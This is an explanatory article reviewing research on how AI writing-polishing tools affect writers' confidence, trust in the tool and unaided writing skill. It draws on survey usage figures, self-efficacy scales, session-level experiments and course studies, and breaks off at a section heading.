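# Writing with AI polishing tools: effects on confidence, trust and skill

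## Confidence, trust, finished text and unaided skill

In AI polishing, a person writes a text and then asks a language model to correct or rephrase it. People do this in chatbots such as ChatGPT and in the editing functions of word processors and email programs. The person supplies the ideas and a first draft, which distinguishes polishing from asking a model to write the text. Researchers in education, psychology and human–computer interaction study how polishing affects people's confidence as writers, their trust in the tool, and how well they write without it.

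An office manager might write to a supplier: "Due to the fact that the delivery was late two times in May we are wanting to ask if a refund could be possible. Also the boxes was wet, which is not the first time it happens." If she asks a chatbot to polish this, it might return: "Two deliveries arrived late in May, and the boxes were wet, as has happened before. We would like to request a refund for both deliveries."

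The new paragraph is shorter and grammatical, and the supplier will find it easier to act on, so her assisted performance, the quality of the text she produces with the tool, has gone up. Her unaided performance, the quality of what she would write without it (on a paper form at the supplier's counter, for example), may not have changed. She may have noticed that "due to the fact that" was gone and drop it next time, or she may have copied the reply without reading it. Her self-efficacy, here her belief that she can write a clear complaint by herself, could rise or fall when she sees the two versions side by side. Her trust, her belief that the tool will reliably help, could also fall, since she had asked about "a refund" and the model changed this to a refund for both deliveries.

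Each of these can change while the others stay the same. If the company behind the chatbot switches to a better model, her emails improve even though she has learned nothing. If she reads a newspaper story about a chatbot that invented a legal case, her trust drops, but her emails and her ability stay the same. A month of evening classes could improve her unaided writing without raising her confidence, because people who learn more grammar also see more of their own mistakes. Praise from her boss can raise her confidence without any change in her writing, even if the praise was for an email that the model had polished.

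### Where belief in one's own ability comes from

Because "confidence" is too loose a term for experiments, research on writing mostly uses a narrower idea from the psychologist Albert Bandura, self-efficacy. This is a person's belief that they can organise and carry out the actions needed for a particular result. It is specific to a task, so the office manager may be sure of her emails and doubt that she could write a report. *Fostering engagement in the digital age*, a study of people learning to write in English with AI help, summarises Bandura's theory that self-efficacy strongly influences students' aspirations, motivation and eventual achievement, and that four kinds of experience shape it. People draw on their own successes and failures at the task (mastery experience), on watching others do it, on what others tell them about their competence, and on their bodily and emotional state,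 such as a racing heart before an exam.

A polishing tool affects all four sources of self-efficacy to some degree, but its effect on mastery is less straightforward. Bandura held that the effect of a success on self-efficacy depends on how the person explains it, including how much outside help they had. If the office manager counts her good email as her own work, she has had a mastery experience, but if she credits the tool, the experience is closer to watching someone else succeed. That is less encouraging, because people are most encouraged by the success of others who resemble them, and a program that repairs a paragraph in two seconds does not resemble her much.

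The tool affects a writer's encouragement and mood more directly. Chatbots often compliment a draft and then change most of its sentences, so praise arrives with a long list of corrections. The writer may also feel relieved that her grammar has been checked before she sends a message.

Studies of ordinary writing courses give some idea of what polishing tools add and take away. In *Student perspectives on writing self-efficacy in first-year composition* (2026), Ferris and Eckstein followed 252 university students through ten weeks of instruction. Writing self-efficacy rose significantly, and the students credited feedback, writing practice, the design of the course, and their own goals and effort. These may not be the actual causes, but they fit Bandura's list well: practice and effort supply mastery, and feedback supplies encouragement. Polishing provides a great deal of something like feedback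 but removes some of the practice, so the theory alone does not predict whether self-efficacy will rise or fall.

### Trust and reliance

Trust is a belief about the tool, and reliance is what the writer does with the tool's output. The office manager trusts the chatbot if she expects its corrections to be right. She relies on it when she sends the email with "both deliveries" still in it. If she was owed money for only one delivery, she has over-relied, meaning she accepted output that was wrong.

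Trust and reliance usually go together, but not always. A student may think highly of a chatbot but not use it because of a rule. In Gallup's *AI Is Routine for College Students, Despite Campus Limits*, an October 2025 survey of 3,801 American students, 42% said their school discourages the use of AI and another 11% said it prohibits it. Conversely, someone writing in a weak second language may accept every edit from a tool she considers mediocre because she thinks her own draft is worse. Reliance therefore depends on how much the writer expects of the tool compared with herself, so an insecure writer may rely on a tool more than a secure writer who trusts it equally.

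Researchers normally measure trust with a questionnaire, and they can measure reliance by logging which edits the writer accepts. Analyses also need to separate trust from self-efficacy. *When does ChatGPT help or hinder?*, a review of 26 studies of college students learning English, includes a study of 572 participants in China that did this. The researchers fitted a structural equation model, a set of regressions estimated together. Higher trust in AI writing tools was associated with lower writing anxiety, partly directly and partly through higher writing self-efficacy. However, the researchers chose the direction of those paths from theory. A writer who is already confident might find a tool easier to trust because she can catch its mistakes, which would produce the same correlations.

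### Rating scales and the wording problem

The quickest way to measure self-efficacy is to ask for a single rating, such as how sure someone is, from 0 to 100, that they can write a good complaint letter. This takes five seconds, so an experimenter can repeat it before and after every round of editing. But a single answer is very noisy, and it doesn't distinguish someone who doubts her grammar from someone who has run out of ideas.

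Longer scales deal with both problems. A standard one is the Self-Efficacy for Writing Scale, from 2013. *The longitudinal interplay among L2 writing self-efficacy, self-regulated writing strategies* describes a version with 15 statements, which Chinese learners of English rated from 1 to 5. Five statements concern ideas ("I can think of good ideas to write about"), five concern conventions ("I can use correct grammar"), and five concern self-regulation ("I can get back to writing if I get distracted"). The version in *Epistemological Beliefs and Writing Self-Efficacy as Predictors of Second Language Writing Anxiety* has 16 statements and runs from 0 to 100. Scores do not convert neatly between the two, because someone who chose 4 on the first version, which is three-quarters of the way from 1 to 5, might not have chosen 75 on the second.

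None of the statements quoted above mentions a tool, and in 2013 there was little reason to mention one. Now a student's rating depends on whether she takes "can" to include using one. Someone who says they can reach Leeds by ten normally assumes a train. A student who has polished every essay with a chatbot for two years may likewise assume the chatbot when she rates "I can write grammatically correct sentences". She has handed in correct sentences each time, so 90 is an honest answer. If the statement ended with "on my own", her honest answer might be 55. The two ratings don't contradict each other, because self-efficacy is specific to a task and these are different tasks. The same applies to "I can write a good essay". Bandura advised that the items of a scale should represent the specific demands of the task, and having or not having the tool is now one of those demands.

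The ambiguity affects some parts of the scale more than others. A model can do nearly all of the grammar and spelling and supply some of the ideas, but it does not stop writers from being distracted by their phones. Vague wording could therefore inflate the conventions score without changing the self-regulation score, which would look like a real gain in confidence about grammar.

The ambiguity of "I can" also causes trouble in before-and-after studies. Suppose students fill in the scale before they have ever used a polishing tool, and again after six weeks with one. The first time, "I can" means unaided, but the second time it may mean with the tool. Psychologists call this a response shift, and it could raise the average by ten points without any student feeling more capable.

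Studies can separate confidence in writing with a model from confidence in writing without one by collecting a rating for each. *Self-efficacy for writing and written text quality of upper secondary students*, a Swedish study, collected two ratings in the same way, with students rating the writing scale for both Swedish and English. *Self-Efficacy and Strategy in AI-Assisted Academic Writing* goes some way towards this for AI. It followed 32 Chinese doctoral students through a 16-week AI-supported course and tracked their writing, revision and AI self-efficacy separately. Measuring revision separately is particularly useful here because polishing tools take over that work.

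Yao and Fan (2026), in *Self-efficacy in AI-assisted L2 academic writing* (L2 means second language), built a self-efficacy scale specifically for writing with AI. They surveyed 680 Chinese university students of English and randomly split the sample in half. They ran an exploratory factor analysis, which looks for groups of items that rise and fall together, on one half and tested whether the same grouping held in the other. It did, with 11 items in three groups: regulating the writing process with AI, handling language with AI, and using AI ethically and with integrity. The older scale, which covers ideas, conventions and self-regulation, has no counterpart to the integrity group.

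The items hang together closely. Yao and Fan report a Cronbach's alpha of 0.94, a statistic that normally runs from 0 to 1. In its standardised form, alpha depends on the number of items k and their average correlation r:

α = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With 11 items, an alpha of 0.94 implies an average correlation of about 0.59 between items, which is good evidence that they measure something in common. To identify what they measure, Yao and Fan cite correlations with established questionnaires on second-language writing self-efficacy and writing anxiety. The correlation with the older self-efficacy measure shows that students who rate themselves high on one tend to rate themselves high on the other, but every student in the sample could still feel 20 points more capable with the tool than without it. A high score on the new scale therefore reflects confidence in writing with AI, which the scale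 was designed to distinguish from belief in unaided ability.

### Grading with and without the tool

To measure writing performance, several raters usually score essays against a rubric, ideally without knowing who had help. If a student polished an essay with AI at home, the grade measures assisted performance, however strict the marking. A teacher who does not know whether the student used AI cannot tell whether the grade reflects assisted or unaided performance.

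To measure unaided performance, the researcher has to take the tool away and set a new piece of writing, preferably on a different topic, so that a student cannot simply remember the polished sentences. Call the grade with the tool A and the grade without it U. The difference A − U is what the tool adds to the text today. The effect of the tool on skill is a different sum, and it needs a comparison group that wrote without the tool over the same period:

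effect on skill = (U after − U before) for tool users − (U after − U before) for the comparison group

If tool users go from 60 to 63 on unaided essays while the comparison group goes from 60 to 68, the tool users have improved, but by five points less than they would have without the tool. This failure to gain skill is different from skill atrophy, in which their unaided grade would have fallen below 60. Without the comparison group, the three-point rise would have looked like a success. Researchers also need unaided grades to judge calibration, which is how closely people's estimates of their ability match their measured ability.

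### How common polishing is

Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) provide the best count of actual behaviour in *How People Use ChatGPT*, a study by OpenAI and academic economists. They used a language model to sort about 1.1 million sampled conversations from consumer accounts, so that no person read the messages. Writing fell from 36% of messages in July 2024 to 24% a year later. But total traffic grew from 451 million to 2,627 million messages a day over roughly the same period, so writing messages roughly quadrupled, to about 630 million a day. Writing was the most common use at work, accounting for 40% of work messages.

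About two-thirds of the writing messages asked ChatGPT to modify text the user had supplied. That overstates polishing, because it includes translation and the generation of summaries and arguments. Editing or critiquing supplied text made up 10.6% of all messages over the year, and writing as a whole made up 28.1%, so about 38% of writing messages were in this narrower category. That category still includes requests for criticism alone and some requests about text written by someone else. But the sample misses polishing done in business and education accounts, by anyone under 18, or with any tool other than ChatGPT.

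Newer figures suggest that the practice has kept growing. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (August 2026) put the number of people using ChatGPT at more than a billion and still listed writing among the leading uses. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) shows that in September 2026 writing came up more often in work messages than in others. Gallup's workplace survey for the second quarter of 2026, reported in Kemp's *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points*, found that 52% of American workers use AI in their jobs and that 51% of those, or about a quarter of the workforce, use it for writing and editing. This figure includes both drafting and polishing.

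Students use AI more often to polish their writing than to write papers. Gallup found that 54% use it at least weekly to edit or improve their writing, while 36% use it that often to write papers. These percentages probably describe students who already use AI rather than all students, because 64% reported at least weekly use for help with coursework they do not understand, while only 57% of all students use AI in their coursework at least weekly. The general public uses AI for writing less often. According to YouGov's *Who uses AI to write?*, 17% of Americans in 2026 used AI to write at least weekly, up from 12% a year earlier, while the share who never do so fell from 60% to 51%.

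YouGov found that the people who use AI to write are mostly not the least confident writers. A spring 2026 student survey by Eleanor Henricksen and John Gallagher fits with that. The blogger levon003 (2026), in *Research paper*, noted that 84% of their respondents used generative AI at least once a week, yet their preprint is titled "Students still think they write better than GenAI, but not equally". Students can evidently use AI often and still think well of their own writing. Surveys taken at one time cannot show whether using AI leaves that opinion intact or whether confident writers were quicker to adopt it.

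## How confidence and trust change during a writing session

In *Authorship Drift*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) asked 302 participants writing an essay with a language model to rate, at every step, their confidence that they could do the task alone and their trust in the model. On average, confidence fell a little with each exchange, and trust rose by almost the same amount.

### The experiment

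The participants were native English speakers who had used a language model in the past month, recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research studies. Each had 30 minutes to write an argumentative essay of at least 300 words, on a question from an English exam that American secondary-school students take for university credit. They wrote in a text editor beside a chat panel running OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which they could ask for anything from a synonym to a complete draft. Those who wrote the best tenth of the essays earned double pay. The median participant wrote for about 23 minutes, and Park and colleagues excluded ten people who wrote for less than five.

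Before the essay, participants rated from 1 to 7 how confident they were that they could complete academic English writing tasks on their own, and how much they trusted language models to support them. Whenever they wanted to send a new prompt, the interface locked the chat and the editor until they had rated the same two things for the essay they were writing. They rated both once more after their last exchange. Each of these later ratings came after the writer had read the model's latest reply and had a chance to use it. Both confidence questions included the words "on your own", so the answers most likely reflect confidence in writing without the tool.

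Participants sent 1,410 prompts, an average of 4.67 each, ranging from 1 to 25. About 26% of the prompts asked for an outline or a draft of all or part of the essay, 22% for edits, 16% for information, 13% for ideas, and 7% for feedback on what the participant had written. The rest were mostly thanks, pasted text and small questions about spelling or wording.

Polishing falls mainly in the editing category, but that category also includes other work. Some participants asked the model for a draft and then for edits, so it was improving its own text. The averages therefore combine polishing and ghostwriting.

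### A small average and some large losses

To estimate the trend, Park and colleagues fitted a mixed-effects regression, which finds an average rate of change while allowing each person a different starting level and a different rate. Self-efficacy fell by 0.115 points per turn and trust rose by 0.111. Over the average session of 4.67 turns, this gives:

fall in self-efficacy = 4.67 × 0.115 ≈ 0.54 points

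rise in trust = 4.67 × 0.111 ≈ 0.52 points

The losses of about a quarter of the writers are enough to account for the whole average fall of half a point on the seven-point scale. Of the 302 participants, 83 finished at least two points below where they had started, a loss that would take more than 17 turns at the average rate. If each of them had lost exactly two points and nobody else had changed, the average fall would have been 83 × 2 / 302, or 0.55 points.

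The two-point threshold allows for the noise in single ratings. The usual safeguard is the minimal detectable change, the smallest difference between two ratings that is unlikely to be noise:

MDC = 1.96 × √2 × SEM

SEM is the standard error of measurement, the typical error in a single rating. The 1.96 sets the confidence level at 95%, and the √2 accounts for the error in both ratings used to calculate a change. Park and colleagues put the MDC at 2.080 points for self-efficacy and 2.037 for trust, which implies a typical error of about three-quarters of a point. Participants could choose only whole numbers, so the researchers rounded the MDC to 2 and sorted everyone into five patterns.

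| Pattern | What the ratings did | Self-efficacy | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Never moved two points from the start | 56.6% | 76.5% |
| Decrease | Ended at least two points lower | 27.5% | 1.0% |
| Recovery | Fell at least two points, then came back to within one | 10.9% | 5.3% |
| Increase | Ended at least two points higher | 4.0% | 15.6% |
| Reversion | Rose at least two points, then came back to within one | 1.0% | 1.7% |

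During the session, 38% of the writers lost two points of confidence, and a little over a quarter of those regained it before the end. Initial ratings did not predict these losses, as the stable, decrease and recovery groups started at similar averages of 6.04, 6.00 and 6.12.

Those high starting points distort the table. Someone who begins at 6 can fall by five points but rise by only one, so she could never have entered the increase group. This lack of room at the top may explain much of the contrast between 27.5% falling and 4.0% rising. It also affects Park and colleagues' finding that trust rose mainly among people who began with little of it (an average of 4.00, against 5.96 for the stable group). Nobody who began at 6 or 7 could have gained two points, so the sorting rule guaranteed part of that difference.

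### Edits, feedback and trust

Writers whose confidence fell used a larger share of their prompts for editing than writers whose confidence stayed stable. They also moved more often from requesting a draft straight to requesting edits, or from one editing request to the next. Among writers who lost confidence, those who regained it asked for feedback more than those who did not. "Can you refine this and polish it up?" counted as an editing prompt, while pasting in a draft and asking "What do you think?" counted as a request for feedback. The model makes the changes after an editing prompt, but after a request for feedback the writer still has to decide what to change and do it herself.

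The evidence about editing is much stronger than the evidence about feedback. The researchers tested five kinds of prompt, and the test statistic for feedback corresponds to a p-value of about 0.035. Even if prompts had nothing to do with confidence, at least one of five such tests would give a result that strong about one time in six. The recovery group also had only 33 people, and the 302 participants sent only 105 requests for feedback in total.

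Session length could also explain why recovery and feedback occur together, since both take time. A writer can lose two points in a single exchange, but losing and regaining them takes at least two exchanges. Writers who stay longer are also more likely to have a draft worth getting feedback on.

Trust went with a smaller loss of confidence. In the regression, the change in self-efficacy per turn depended on how much the writer trusted the model:

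change per turn = −0.115 + 0.038 × (trust − 6)

The 6 is the average trust rating. Even a writer who gave the model the maximum of 7 would lose 0.077 points per turn, or 0.36 over an average session. A writer who rated it 4 would lose 0.191 per turn, or 0.89 over the session.

Park and colleagues suggest that trust may act as a buffer, for example by letting a writer treat the model as a resource instead of a rival. But a writer who finds the topic easy is likely to be pleased with both herself and the help, which could raise her ratings of confidence and trust together. Confident writers also gained trust faster, which fits either explanation. The survey of 572 participants in China also did not establish whether trust raises confidence or confidence raises trust. It is unclear whether GPT-4.1 deserved the extra trust, since writers have little to check the model's help against when an essay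 has no right answer.

### Whose essay it was

The researchers measured both actual and perceived authorship. To measure actual authorship, they compared the final essay with everything the model had contributed, excluding anything the participant had typed first. They counted shared three-word sequences to detect copying and compared embeddings (lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text) to detect paraphrasing. To measure perceived authorship, they asked participants to rate how much they felt like the author and how much control they had.

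Writers whose confidence fell used more of the model's wording and ideas than writers whose confidence stayed stable. They also felt least like the author, stable writers felt most like the author, and those whose confidence recovered came in between. Stable writers also felt more in control than either of the other groups. Writers whose trust in the model grew did not differ from the others on any of these measures.

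The copying measure is the share of the model's text that ended up in the essay, not the share of the essay that came from the model. Someone who asks for a long draft and keeps one paragraph gets a low score, even if that paragraph is half of the essay.

Park and colleagues write that falling self-efficacy can undermine authorship, but the loss of authorship could easily come first. A participant who wants to finish quickly might paste in most of a model's draft in the first ten minutes. She would then have a high overlap score and little sense of ownership, and when she rated how well she could do the task alone, she would have done nothing in the session to suggest that she could.

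### Whether the tool caused the fall

Low confidence may be a cause of editing requests rather than a result of them. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025) asked 200 American adults to plan four events, such as a dinner party and a staff retreat. For each event, participants could press a button to see ChatGPT's plan. Those who were less confident about planning an event were more likely to press the button, and they followed the plan more closely when they saw it. Students in a small interview study by Ren and Cho (2026), *Delegating Before Learning*, similarly gave doubt about their own writing as a reason for using AI on emails to instructors.

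An essay writer who is stuck on her second paragraph would therefore be more likely to ask for an edit and to rate her confidence low. Park and colleagues did find lower self-efficacy on turns when people asked for edits than on turns when they asked for ideas, information or feedback. They conclude that heavy use of editing reflects low confidence and may also reinforce it, though their data support the first claim better than the second.

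In Colombatto and colleagues' event-planning studies, declining AI help was linked to higher self-confidence only when people chose whether to get help. In the first study, those who declined the plan finished the task with more confidence in themselves, while those who asked for it finished with more confidence in the AI. The second study randomly assigned 300 people to see a plan or not, and the two groups had the same average self-confidence after the task.

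Average self-confidence was the same in both groups, but self-confidence before the task predicted self-confidence after it less strongly in the group that saw the plans, with a slope of 0.68 against 0.79. This means that people who started with low confidence ended slightly higher than similar people without advice, and people who started with high confidence ended slightly lower. Colombatto and colleagues interpret the flatter slope as a boost from AI advice, but the boost was only for people who started low. If the same applies to essays, writers who start at about 6 out of 7 are the ones who could lose confidence.

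The essay experiment also had no group that wrote without AI. Confidence can fall during a task for other reasons, such as tiredness, running out of time, or finding the question harder than expected. In the second event-planning study, everyone planned the first and last events without advice. Self-confidence was a little lower before the last event than before the first, and the drop was the same whether or not people had seen AI plans in between.

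Other experiments suggest that tiredness alone doesn't explain the fall in confidence. In *The Neurophysiological Paradox of AI-Induced Frustration*, people's belief in their own creativity fell after they created something with AI. The average score on one item, about using creativity to solve problems, fell from 4.10 to 3.67. The control group showed no significant change. A small pilot, *Exploring the Effects of Generative AI Assistance on Writing Self-Efficacy* (2026), also found that confidence fell with sentence-level AI help and barely changed without AI. However, a significant fall in one group and no significant fall in another is weaker evidence than a direct test of the difference between them.

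Asking for ratings may have changed what people did. When asked afterwards, 76.7% of the essay writers said that the questions had not affected how they used the model, and 19.2% said that the questions had distracted them or made them think more about their choices. People may also have been affected without noticing, because rating how well they would write alone, just after reading a fluent paragraph, led them to make a comparison they might not otherwise have made. The interface also showed the previous rating beside each question, which probably kept new ratings close to it and hid some of the change. Researchers could test whether repeated ratings affect writers by asking half of them for ratings only at the start and the end.

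The first rating was also about academic writing in general, while the later ones were about this essay. A good writer with nothing to say on the set topic could rate themselves two points lower at the first in-session rating, regardless of what the model did.

The evidence for a rise in trust is stronger than the evidence on self-efficacy. When Colombatto and colleagues randomly assigned some people to see AI plans, those people ended the task about a quarter of a standard deviation more confident in the AI's information than the others. This difference did not clearly carry over to the last event, which everyone planned alone. The essay experiment shows that a quarter of writers lose a good deal of confidence in their own ability while working with a model, but it does not show how many would have lost it without one.

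### Comparison with the polished version

If the tool does lower confidence, one likely reason is that it gives the writer something to compare herself with. The psychologist Leon Festinger proposed in 1954 that people who have no objective measure of an ability judge it by comparing themselves with others. Comparison with someone better (upward comparison) usually lowers their opinion of themselves. A writer halfway through an essay has no grade to go by. If she pastes in a paragraph that took her ten minutes and gets a smoother one back in two seconds, she judges her own writing against it and may think less of her ability, even though it hasn't changed.

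Park and colleagues offer this as a probable cause of the fall. Reich and Teeny (2025), in *Does Artificial Intelligence Cause Artificial Confidence?*, found something that seems to contradict it. In seven main and four supplementary experiments with 6,801 participants, they showed people identical work but told some that an AI had made it and others that another survey participant had. People then rated to what extent they could have done better.

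People were more confident in their own creative ability when they thought an AI, rather than a person, had made the joke, drawing, story or poem they were shown. After reading a little-known Robert Frost poem, people rated their chances of writing a better one at 3.74 out of 7 if they thought an AI had written it, and at 2.91 if they thought a person had. For a short story about rain, the ratings were 5.00 and 3.90. After reading that story, 23.5% of the people who thought an AI had written it were willing to write one of their own, compared with 14.5% of those who thought a person had. Reich and Teeny attribute the effect to downward comparison, because participants rated the AI as the less able creative writer.

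The participants did not get any better at the task. In one experiment, people read a cartoon caption and then wrote their own. Those who thought an AI had written the first caption rated their own as funnier than the other participants rated theirs. Three raters who did not know which label each writer had seen found no difference in how funny the two groups' captions were (1.92 against 1.98).

These results conflict less with the essay experiment than they seem to, because the two studies measured confidence differently. The essay experiment compared writers' confidence with their own earlier ratings. Reich and Teeny compared an AI label with a human label and did not measure people's confidence before showing them the work. AI-made work may therefore have raised confidence, or only lowered it less than a person's work did.

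Another of their experiments, more relevant to polishing, used a good caption and a poor one for the same cartoon, each shown with either label. The AI label raised people's confidence by 0.42 points, while seeing the poor caption instead of the good one raised it by 1.40, more than three times as much. A polished paragraph is usually better than the writer's draft, at least in grammar, so its quality lowers her confidence more than the AI label raises it. And because the paragraph makes her own points, she can't tell herself that the other author had a better idea.

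The kind of writing matters too. When the text was a factual paragraph about rain, the label made no difference (3.05 against 3.03), and participants thought the AI and the human equally able. Most people probably see correcting grammar and tightening sentences as closer to factual work than to poetry. If so, writers who ask for corrections get no comfort from knowing that a machine made them. For the same reason, AI help with a short story might hurt confidence less than AI help with a report.

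People's low opinion of AI as a creative writer can also change. In two supplementary experiments, Reich and Teeny described the AI as having more or less emotional depth, or as more or less authentic. People who read the more flattering description had less confidence in their own creativity. Every good edit similarly gives writers evidence of what the tool can do. Rising trust in the model could therefore reduce the advantage that the AI label gave the writer, although in the essay experiment writers with more trust lost less confidence.

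Writers may judge their own draft more harshly against the tool's version because they wrote theirs first. *Me vs. the machine?* describes experiments on personal advice in which some people wrote their own advice before seeing ChatGPT's and others wrote it afterwards. Those who wrote first rated the quality of ChatGPT's advice higher, while those who saw ChatGPT's advice first rated their own as less authentic. Polishing follows the first order, since the writer's draft always comes before the tool's version.

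*Comparing Human Ability with Generative AI* points out that the effects of upward comparison vary, and that people tend to suffer when they dwell on their own disadvantage. A writer who thinks "I could do that next time" may feel encouraged. If the comparison account is right, confidence should fall after the model returns rewritten text and hold up after it returns only comments. The essay experiment fits this prediction, but it also fits the simpler idea that writers who are stuck ask for edits. To separate the two, an experimenter would have to randomly assign writers to see either a rewritten paragraph or a list of comments on their own paragraph.

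### Who gets the credit

When a writer compares her draft with the polished version, the comparison affects how good a writer she thinks she is. If the text later succeeds, what she learns about herself depends on how much of the credit she gives herself, as in Bandura's account of success.

Ren and Cho modeled how students write emails to their instructors, first without AI and then with AI writing the message and the student checking it. In the first model, a friendly reply adds a little to the student's confidence in her own communication, while in the second it adds to her confidence in using the system. This is a hypothesis based on interviews with twelve students, and it concerns the extreme case where the AI does the writing. Students in the interviews also used AI just to correct spelling and grammar, and a student who uses it that way can fairly claim most of the credit for a good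 reply.

The first event-planning study fits this hypothesis, since people who took the AI's plan gained confidence in the AI and people who refused it gained confidence in themselves. The second study complicates it. Among people randomly given a plan, those who copied more of it ended up with more confidence in both the AI and themselves. The link with self-confidence was weaker, and it is only a correlation because people chose how much to copy. But it suggests that people can give the tool more credit without giving themselves less.

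One explanation is that people count the tool's work as their own. *The Comparative Trap* (2026) describes research suggesting that people treat their command of AI, and what it produces, as part of their own abilities. The office manager with the polished complaint would then think that she writes good complaints. Asking how she would do "on her own" is meant to exclude the tool's help, but that works only if she can tell which part of her success was hers.

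People also seem to give AI less credit than they would give a person for similar help. *AnchoredAI* (2025) cites work in which writers did this consistently. *Where Do I 'Add the Egg'?* (2025) cites an experiment in which people claimed authorship more often when AI had helped with a text than when a person had, and evidence that people feel less ownership the less they write. So someone who has a chatbot correct her letter may keep more of the credit than someone who asks a colleague, and her confidence may hold up better, whether or not that is justified.

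For polishing, it would help to know which aspects of the text people consider their own work. *AI Personalization Paradox* (2026) asked participants to rate their own contribution to the ideas, the structure, the wording and the text overall, and then to rate the AI's. On these scales, the office manager could give herself full marks for ideas and low marks for wording. She might then still be sure that she knows what to complain about but doubt that she can phrase it.

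The writers in the essay experiment also had very little to take credit for, since nobody received a grade or a reader's reply before the last rating. Park and colleagues note that the writers saw frequent signs of the model's competence and few of their own. Outside a laboratory, signs of success such as a mark, a reply or a refund come later, and by then the writer has to remember which parts were their own work and which were the AI's. *The AI Memory Gap* (2025) reports that people misremember what they created with AI and what they created without it. Since the essay writers took part in only one session, nobody knows whether those who lost two points felt the same a week later. The office manager might feel clumsy on Monday when she sees the polished version, but by Friday count the refund as proof that she writes a good letter.

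## Which kinds of use raise confidence and which lower it

The writers in the essay experiment could use the model however they liked, and about a quarter of them lost confidence in writing on their own. Other researchers have compared people with and without AI help, or told people exactly how to use it, and several found that confidence rose. What those gains mean for someone like the office manager depends on how the researchers formed their groups, what they asked people to rate, and whether anyone later wrote without the tool.

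### Studies in which confidence rose

Noy and Zhang (2023), in *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, ran an early experiment with about 450 professionals, including marketers, grant writers, consultants and managers. Each person did two writing tasks typical of their job, such as a press release or a delicate email. Between the tasks, a random half signed up for ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, and could choose to use it for the second. The other half signed up for an unrelated document editor, so both groups had to sign up for a tool. After each task, participants rated from 1 to 10 how skilled or effective they had felt while doing it.

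The offer of ChatGPT raised self-efficacy ratings by 0.19 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.01 to 0.39, so the true effect could be zero. An earlier version of the paper, with slightly fewer people, gave 0.20 (p = 0.060) and listed higher self-efficacy among its main findings. The estimate probably understates the effect of using ChatGPT, because a fifth of the people who got the offer ignored it, and 10–20% of the comparison group used ChatGPT anyway. Noy and Zhang put the gap in use between the groups at 60 percentage points or more. The effect on people who used ChatGPT only because of the offer would then be at most 0.19 / 0.6, or about 0.32 standard deviations. The margin of error grows by the same factor, so this effect could also be zero.

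This is weak evidence about polishing, because most people who used ChatGPT handed in its text with few or no changes. Most of those who said they had edited it spent two minutes or less on the task after pasting it in. Noy and Zhang also showed some of the ChatGPT group the text they had written for the first task and let them improve it with ChatGPT. Of these, 17% used ChatGPT to edit their text, 19% replaced it with ChatGPT's version, and the rest left it alone.

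Nobody had to do a later task without ChatGPT. The rating also measured how people had felt while working, which most of them did with ChatGPT. A manager who pasted in a good press release could truthfully report feeling effective and still dread writing one alone.

Courses come closer to polishing, since students usually write at least part of the draft themselves. *Can ChatGPT Strengthen Students’ Confidence in Business Email Writing?* (Sari, Pattipeilohy and Putra, 2026) compared two classes of 35 business students in Ambon, Indonesia. The same lecturer taught both classes for 12 weeks, and both wrote the same weekly emails, such as complaints and requests. One class used ChatGPT while drafting and revising, for feedback on things like grammar, organisation and tone. The other got feedback from the lecturer and classmates.

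Before and after the course, students rated 20 statements about their business emails from 1 to 5, for a total between 20 and 100. The average total rose from 59.83 to 79.23 in the ChatGPT class and from 59.80 to 66.06 in the other class. The average rating per statement rose from 3 ("neutral") to almost 4 ("agree") in the ChatGPT class and from 3 to 3.3 in the other. After the course, the lowest total in the ChatGPT class and the highest total in the other class were both 72.

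The difference between the classes at the end of the course was 3.89 standard deviations. By the usual convention, 0.8 is already a large effect. One reason for the huge figure is that the students gave remarkably similar answers. Before the course, all 70 of them scored between 51 and 64. An effect size divides the difference between groups by the spread within them:

d = (79.23 − 66.06) / 3.39 ≈ 3.9

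If the spread had been 10 points, the same 13-point difference would have given an effect size of 1.3, which is still large.

Sari and colleagues used two existing classes rather than assigning students at random, so other differences between the classes, such as one being more sociable, could have affected the result. The lecturer also knew which class had the new method, and the students may have been excited to try it. The statements students rated covered skills such as organising an email, using correct grammar and getting the tone right, but none was about writing without ChatGPT. After three months of revising every email with ChatGPT, students may have counted its help in their ratings, so some of the 19 points may be due to the response shift described earlier.

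The researchers measured the outcome with questionnaires. They did not grade any emails that students had written alone, although both classes practised writing emails independently in week 11 and could have been tested then.

Huang and Chen (2026), in *Beyond grammar*, measured both the writing performance and the confidence of 53 undergraduates learning Chinese as a second language. For eight weeks, one group got feedback from ChatGPT while writing, and the other got the usual support from a teacher. The ChatGPT group scored higher on the final writing test and gained more self-efficacy in ideas, conventions and self-regulation, the same three areas as the older Self-Efficacy for Writing Scale. In interviews, students said they liked being able to get feedback at any time and without pressure, though some worried about relying on it too much and sounding formulaic.

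This was also a quasi-experiment, in which the researchers compared two groups without assigning students to them at random. The higher test scores show a gain in skill only if the students wrote the final test without ChatGPT. The confidence scores are open to the same doubt, because a student who has just used ChatGPT to do well on a test has good reason to feel sure of her grasp of writing conventions.

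### A course in which confidence barely moved

Lu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Can GenAI help undergraduate students become independent writers?*, followed 61 Chinese undergraduates who practised academic writing with AI feedback. Their interest in writing increased, but their self-efficacy rose only slightly. The researchers report change over time but no comparison with a class without AI, so ordinary teaching may have produced the same gains. Self-efficacy rises in ordinary writing courses too, as it did among the first-year students Ferris and Eckstein followed.

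Lu and colleagues also measured feedback literacy, or how well people understand and use feedback. The students got better at appreciating feedback, handling their feelings about it and acting on it, but improved little at judging it. They also reported using more strategies for producing and revising text, but monitoring their own work slightly less. Students who change their essays more readily but are little better at judging whether the changes are right have little reason to feel more capable.

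Confidence rose 19 points in the Ambon course and hardly at all in the course Lu and colleagues studied. The courses differ in many ways, any of which could explain the gap. Business emails are short and follow a pattern, so a student can quickly see that hers have improved. An academic essay takes longer to write and is harder to judge. The students in Ambon also started in the middle of the scale, so their scores had plenty of room to rise.

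### Pasting compared with drafting first

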